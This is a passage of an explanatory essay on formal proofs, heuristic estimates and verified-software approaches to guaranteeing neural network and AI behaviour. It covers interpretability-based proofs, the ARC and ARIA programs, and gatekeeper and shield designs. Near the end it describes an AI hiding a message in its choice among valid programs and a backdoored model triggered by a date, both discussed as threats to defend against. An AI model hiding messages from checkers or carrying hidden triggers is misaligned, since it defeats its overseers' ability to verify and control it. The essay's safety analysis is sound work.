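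A network that worked exactly as this explanation describes would give the right answer with equal confidence for every pair, so a single run would check it. The proof builds this ideal network and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the difference is too small to change which answer scores highest, the real network is right.

Of 100 networks, 45 had a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95%, but for about half the guarantee was 0%. The average guarantee was 50.4%, while checking every pair showed that the average accuracy was 100%. The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The time saved would grow with the number of reorderings.

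Inspecting the failures showed that 45 networks did not fit the explanation. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. An explanation from earlier research gave a bound of 0% for every network. Experiments that altered the networks' activations had seemed to support that earlier explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network where it could not be true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general test of whether an explanation is accurate and simple. A low bound doesn't refute an explanation, though, because the proof may make poor use of it.

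### A language model with 33 million weights

Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them and reports a trial on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is a separate network that represents the activations of many layers at once, using a few active features from a large dictionary.

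The proof follows this description through the model. If the description is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ at one layer, then at the next layer

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a change and $e_l$ is the new error it introduces. Part of $e_l$ arises when several features act on the same ReLU, because their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The proof keeps the strongest feature at each unit and treats the rest as error.

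In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total on average. Penalizing the other features during training raised this to 80%, while the description's error grew by about 20%.

The proof still gave no useful bound for the whole model. Its bounds were nonvacuous only within a single layer of ReLUs, and the researchers haven't yet worked out the corresponding error terms for attention and normalization. Errors also compound with depth, as they do in norm-based generalization bounds.

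### Features as a measure of complexity

A dictionary of features can also be part of a statistical bound. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, by Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, starts from a trained language model and a sparse autoencoder, which describes one layer's activations with a few active features, and keeps both fixed. A stand-in model replaces those activations with reconstructions that each use at most 64 features. These features come from a pool of $P$ of the dictionary's $m$ features.

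The bound is the stand-in's loss on 70,000 passages of web text plus several allowances, which the table lists in bits per token.

| Part of the bound | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in's loss | 7.35 | 6.39 |
| Difference between the model and its reconstruction | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Text that needs features outside the pool | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Penalty for choosing the pool | 6.96 | 6.49 |
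| Total, including sampling error | 14.86 | 13.60 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 17.97 |

The guarantee covers the language model with its original weights, not just the stand-in. But it applies to an equal mixture of the model's predictions and uniform guessing, which can raise the loss by up to one bit. The bound is 0.8 bits better than random guessing for GPT-2 small and 4.4 bits better for Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights.

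Nearly half of each total is the penalty for choosing the pool, and most of that penalty comes from a crude formula. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use $P\ln(em/P)$ nats as an upper limit on the information needed to specify a pool of $P$ features out of $m$. GPT-2's pool contains 24,390 of the 24,576 features, so the formula gives about 24,600 nats. But naming the 186 features left out would specify the same pool in about 1,090 nats. With that figure, the penalty falls to 1.5 bits and the whole bound to about 9.4 bits.

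Even that penalty is unnecessary if the pool comes from separate text, as it did in these experiments. The penalty is also a poor measure of the language model's complexity, because it depends only on the sizes of the pool, dictionary and sample, and on the range of the loss. It would be zero if the pool contained the whole dictionary.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the fixed model would give a tighter bound. From their figures, that bound would be below 8 bits for GPT-2 small with the same mixed predictions. They prefer their own bound because it connects generalization to the model's internal features.

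They also suggest using the number of active features as an alarm for unfamiliar input. On random tokens, the average count rose from 52 to 79 for GPT-2 small and from 60 to 78 for Gemma-2B. But their proposed threshold of 500 would never have triggered the alarm for GPT-2 small, whose highest count was 419. For Gemma-2B, at most 16% of the counts could have exceeded 500, because the average was 78.

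### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded Gross and colleagues' work but doesn't expect proofs to scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the notion of proof is "too strict". A proof has to bound the effect of every interaction between parts of a network, including those that have nothing to do with the behavior being studied. Showing that such interactions have no hidden pattern can be extremely difficult. ARC compares this to proving that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. No one could prove that when ARC wrote, but treating the digits as random gives the same estimate immediately.

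ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which give a best estimate on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. The estimate changes if someone finds more. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, ARC followed roughly the same steps as the 95.3% proof but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

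But a heuristic estimate can be wrong in either direction. A backdoor is the kind of structure an explanation might miss. ARC hopes to address this by developing the explanation alongside the network during training.

### Surprise accounting

Without a proof, we need another way to judge an explanation. ARC adds the surprise of the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once we have it, with both measured in bits.

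ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is $256\log_2(4/3)$, or about 106 bits, which brings the total to about 107 bits.

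A better explanation is that the circuit's bottom half is the negation of its top half. The OR of anything and its negation is TRUE, so no surprise remains. This explanation takes 15 bits for the NOT gates, 7 for the matching pairs of AND and OR gates, and 1 for the last gate, for a total of 23.

The description-length bound also trades length against fit:

| | Description-length bound | Surprise accounting |
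|---|---|---|
| Length | Bits needed to write down the model | Bits needed to state the explanation |
| Fit | Average loss on the training examples | Surprise left in the network's behavior |
| Chosen in advance | A code for models | A class of random networks to compare with |
| How the terms combine | Length per example, under a square root, plus the loss | Length plus remaining surprise |
| Allowance for an unlucky sample | $\ln(1/\delta)$ | None |
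| Result | A limit on error on new data | A score for the explanation |

The two lengths measure different things. "Always TRUE" is a very short description of the circuit's outputs, but it doesn't explain why these particular gates produce them. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and adds length for the patterns someone has to notice in it.

A poor choice of code in advance only loosens a generalization bound, but in surprise accounting a different prior assumption might change which explanation scores best. For example, counting one bit for the last gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely, and no theorem establishes which assumption is right.

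### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC settled on the more concrete goal of learning more about a network's outputs from its weights than random sampling can reveal (ARC, *Competing with sampling*). Sampling is weakest for rare failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a first result for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks of fully connected layers. ARC's researchers gave these networks random weights and estimated their average output on Gaussian inputs without running them. Their software calculates how cumulants, a family of statistics that begins with the mean and variance, change from layer to layer.

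A single ReLU shows why this can be efficient. If its input is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output is exactly $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. Estimating that average by sampling would take about 21,000 random inputs to reach a standard error of 1%. In a wide random network, each unit's input is the sum of many small contributions, so it is close to Gaussian and similar formulas nearly hold. For wide networks, ARC's estimates were more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in experiments.

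ARC compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to extend the method to trained networks, which ARC expects to be much harder. Assuming no hidden structure is reasonable when the weights are random, but training creates structure. The estimates will be reliable only if the method finds the parts of that structure that matter.

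## Does automated theorem proving make guarantees on AI behavior affordable?

ARC turned to estimates because proofs about large networks looked infeasible. Other researchers still want proofs and expect AI systems to write them. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs, which should make some guarantees easier to produce. But the work of writing proofs seldom held up research on generalization bounds.

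### The case for provable safety

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds on the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, yet a 300-line Python program can check any proof in the formal language Metamath in time proportional to the proof's length. People can therefore let an AI system they don't trust search for the proof, as long as they control the checker, because the checker won't accept a false theorem however intelligent the system is.

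Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect many proofs about neural networks, because their inner workings look too messy. Networks are good at learning, but once a network has learned an algorithm, ordinary code can run it. An AI system could write that code directly, or extract it from a trained network, and then prove that it meets a specification. In a toy example from a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, an automated tool worked out how a trained network added numbers and wrote the same algorithm in Python. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

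"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find it. But the theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof, which may amount to trying every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ possible prompts of 200 tokens, so a system could be safe even if every proof of its safety is too long to write down.

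Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a design with three parts:

- A world model predicts what would happen in the world as a result of the AI system's outputs.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. The evidence may be a proof, a proven limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the computation continues.

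Without a world model, a specification can restrict outputs, such as the dose of a drug, but not outcomes, such as harm to the patient. The verifier may check the AI system itself or only its outputs. Checking only the outputs doesn't require anyone to understand how the system works.

Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much. If a proof covers $n$ steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the real system meets the specification with probability at least

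$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If a system makes one decision per second and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the guarantee is 92% for one day and 7% for 30 days. Raising it to 99% for 30 days requires an $\varepsilon$ of about four in a billion. Even with a flawless proof, a team that can establish that $\varepsilon$ only by comparing the model with reality would need about 770 million test steps without an error under the zero-failure rule. Observing that many steps on a single system would take 24 years.

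Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This does not seem to follow, because a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, whereas an attacker only has to predict the consequences of one plan.

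### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) accepts that AI will help find proofs but thinks the hardest work comes earlier, in modeling the world and specifying harm. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered only bugs in the code, and by one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

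Biology is much harder to model than a landing. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell with two billion atoms. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating all 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. It would also require data on the body's initial state that nobody can collect. Scientists have spent millions of hours on such problems, so adding AI systems that only match human experts might not solve them soon.

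*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the guaranteed-safety proposal, argues that a model needn't be exact if it errs only on the side of caution. Such a model, called a "sound overapproximation," allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps for more. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and confirm that no pair would let the virus in. This requires simulating tiny patches of cell membrane instead of whole bodies. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, and it wouldn't cover Dickson's other example, in which someone inserts a harmful sequence into human cells by gene editing.

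Interval arithmetic is also a sound overapproximation, and for deep networks its bounds are usually too loose to rule anything out. The virus check could fail in the same way. If the calculations couldn't rule out entry for most pairs of proteins, the check would reject nearly every sequence, including harmless ones. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* found the claim that "non-vacuous" overapproximations are feasible "risible". Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares what a biological proposal of this kind demands to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The co-author concedes that the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities. The check's usefulness depends on how many harmless sequences it would let through, which nobody can say until someone builds a version of it.

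Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, since the machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. A chatbot's users can't inspect it at all. The co-author proposes combining proofs with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. That is plausible, but users would then have to trust the hardware too.

### The British program

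One large test of these ideas is a £59 million program that Dalrymple initially led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 to show that AI could manage systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

Dalrymple has since canceled the program's plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems because, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

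In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Under Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, the program is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write verified software, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a first demonstration. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed the cybersecurity funding as still open in September 2026. The program will end in late 2027.

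ARIA has thus moved from guaranteeing what AI systems do to using AI systems to guarantee other software. A firewall's specification is much easier to write than a definition of harm, so this retreat from the original goal is sensible if proofs are getting easier to produce and world models aren't.

### The cost of a verified program

The classic example of labor-intensive verification is seL4, a small operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. Gerwin Klein and his team reported in 2009 that they had spent about two person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 on the proof, including the tools they developed for it. Ammann relates that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers in a US military research program, on systems that included a manned helicopter. But proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

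AI has made formal proofs easier to find. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system automatically proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020 and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that success rates on miniF2F, a collection of competition-style math problems, rose from 26% to 63% within a year. General-purpose models have kept improving too, and in November 2025 Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected.

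These results don't show how much AI reduces the work of verifying a large program. A benchmark problem comes with an exact statement to prove, but a team verifying a new program has to decide what the program should do, find an argument that it does so, and repair the proof when the program changes.

Even so, AI could save a lot of labor. If it did 99% of the work on a proof like seL4's, one person could do the rest in about ten weeks.

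There is less evidence about software than about mathematics. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. But she warns that the ability to verify such software hasn't kept pace with the ability to write it. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that a London startup raised $2.2 million for an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. The funding shows that investors are interested, but it doesn't show that the tool works on large programs. In its 2026 funding call, ARIA asked what the most ambitious security-critical systems are that anyone can verify today, so it evidently considered the question open.

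Specifications matter more when proofs are easier to produce. When agents write millions of lines of proof, people can rely on the checker to verify the proof, but they still have to read the specification and the assumptions. Ammann therefore wants tools that look for surprising consequences of a specification and show them to the people responsible for it.

### Which obstacles were a shortage of proofs?

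Researchers had the basic inequalities long before they had useful bounds for large networks. Hoeffding published his in 1963, Vapnik and Chervonenkis published theirs around 1970, and Langford and Caruana were already computing PAC-Bayes bounds for tiny networks in 2001. Dziugaite and Roy's advance in 2017 was to find a posterior with a divergence of only 5,144 nats from the prior. They found it by gradient descent, so more theorem proving in 2001 would not have supplied that number.

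| Obstacle | What overcame it | Could AI-written proofs have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights took too many bits to specify | Noise, random subspaces and rounding | Hardly |
| A random prior contained no information about the task | Training the prior on part of the data | Hardly |
| The formula allowed too large a margin for rare errors | Sharper inequalities | Yes |
| Neighboring words in a text aren't independent | An argument using martingales | Yes |

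Sharper inequalities do tighten bounds. For Dziugaite and Roy's first network, the binary-KL inequality lowered the bound from 24.5% to 16.1%. But the bound would still be vacuous for the same network stored at 32 bits per weight. With a description of 10.4 million nats and 60,000 images, the binary-KL bound would be about $1-e^{-174}$, effectively 100%, even with no training errors.

Automated proof checking would also have caught mistakes like the one in Than and Phan's bound for unmodified ImageNet networks, which fails because one step treats a trained model as independent of its training examples. A proof checker would have rejected that step or forced them to state the independence as an assumption, which readers could see was false.

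Finding a short description of a network is also a search problem, and AI agents might become good at it by inventing better compressors. Under the theorem, this search adds to the description's length, but not always by much. If researchers list a trillion possible codes before seeing the data, choosing the best one afterward adds only 40 bits. If an agent instead designs a new code after seeing the data, the program that decodes it counts as part of the description. With 60,000 images, keeping the penalty to ten percentage points would require the decoder and the compressed network together to fit into about 216 bytes. A decoder of several kilobytes would hardly affect a language-model bound computed from billions of tokens, so agents would have more room to invent codes there.

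A network that has memorized random labels almost never has a short description for a search to find. Zhou and colleagues' formula sets a minimum average description length for any training procedure that overfits, no matter who writes the compressor.

Worst-case verification has a similar limit. Kezins and colleagues' guardrail classifiers failed verification because they missed some toxic texts. A better prover would only have found the counterexamples sooner, though that would still help a developer, who could retrain the classifier and try again. Where the property holds, automation can help with longer proofs and more cases, although verification remains intractable in the worst case.

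The proofs based on mechanistic interpretability are the ones most clearly limited by a lack of labor, since researchers had to devise a new argument by hand for each kind of network. AI agents could write many more of these proofs. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors cancel instead of adding up. If so, more labor wouldn't produce a short proof.

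For physical systems, Ammann hopes to let AI search for certificates that are easier to check than to find. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that is zero at a safe resting point, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. If a controller halves the system's distance $x$ from the target at each step, $V(x) = x^2$ works, because each step divides it by four. Checking these properties is enough to show that the system will settle at the target, so no one has to simulate its paths. If the controller is unstable, no such function exists. For complicated systems, researchers train a neural network to represent $V$. They must then check that $V$ falls from every state, which is itself a worst-case verification problem, though often easier than the original.

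None of these methods can verify assumptions about the world. A proof checker can confirm that a bound follows from the assumption that the data are i.i.d., but it can't establish that next month's users will resemble last month's. A team can test such an assumption or monitor the system for signs that the assumption has failed, but both require data.

### Proofs about everything except the network

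Many of these difficulties disappear if a team proves something about the software surrounding the trained network instead of the network itself. A verified operating system can stop a program from reading files it has no permission to read, whether the program is a calculator or a large language model. The proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained or what inputs it receives, but it doesn't show that the model will make good use of the files it is allowed to read.

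*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes such a design for controllers, the "black-box simplex architecture". A powerful, unverified controller runs the system, and a simple backup controller stands by. At each step, a monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety if the powerful controller continued for two more steps. If not, the backup takes over.

Suppose a neural network drives a car at a steady 20 meters per second and makes two decisions per second. The backup controller only brakes, and it needs 40 meters to stop. Two more decisions take the car 20 meters further, so the monitor has to hand over control when an obstacle is 60 meters away. Guaranteeing that the car stops in time requires no analysis of the neural network, but it requires working brakes and an accurate distance sensor.

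In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) use "shield" to mean a layer that checks, repairs or rejects a system's actions. They contrast shields with penalties during training, which make compliance more likely but can't guarantee it. A shield can fail if the model's concepts don't match those in the specification. In one example, a driving system learns to represent pedestrians as red lights, which does no harm while the car has to stop for both. But an emergency vehicle that uses the same concepts and is allowed to cross red lights could drive into a pedestrian without violating its formal rules.

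A team can also require a proof for each output. An AI system that writes a program might have to prove that the program meets its specification, and a checker would discard any program without a valid proof. This guarantee is stronger than a generalization bound, which might limit the error rate to 1% but would still let those errors through. The checker blocks every program that violates the specification, even if the AI system is trying to cause harm. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker also gives useful feedback in training, because it is harder to cheat than a set of test cases.

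Simpler output guarantees are already practical. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that give zero probability to any output that would break a stated rule, such as the grammar of a programming language. Enforcing a grammar ensures that a program is well formed, but the program may still not do what the user wants.

A correct output may still carry a harmful hidden message. If 1,024 different programs meet the specification, an AI system can encode 10 bits in its choice among them. In the reply, the co-author proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The system could then only give the one right answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Few programming tasks have a unique solution, so in practice a team would have to limit the number of choices instead.

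Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't see it as a substitute for work on AI safety or a competitive replacement for generally capable AI. Much of what people want from generally capable AI is conversation and advice. The co-author agrees that the guaranteed-safety approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable. A checker can verify a program that a chatbot writes, but not the chatbot's advice about a medical symptom or a family quarrel, because there is no formal definition to check that advice against.
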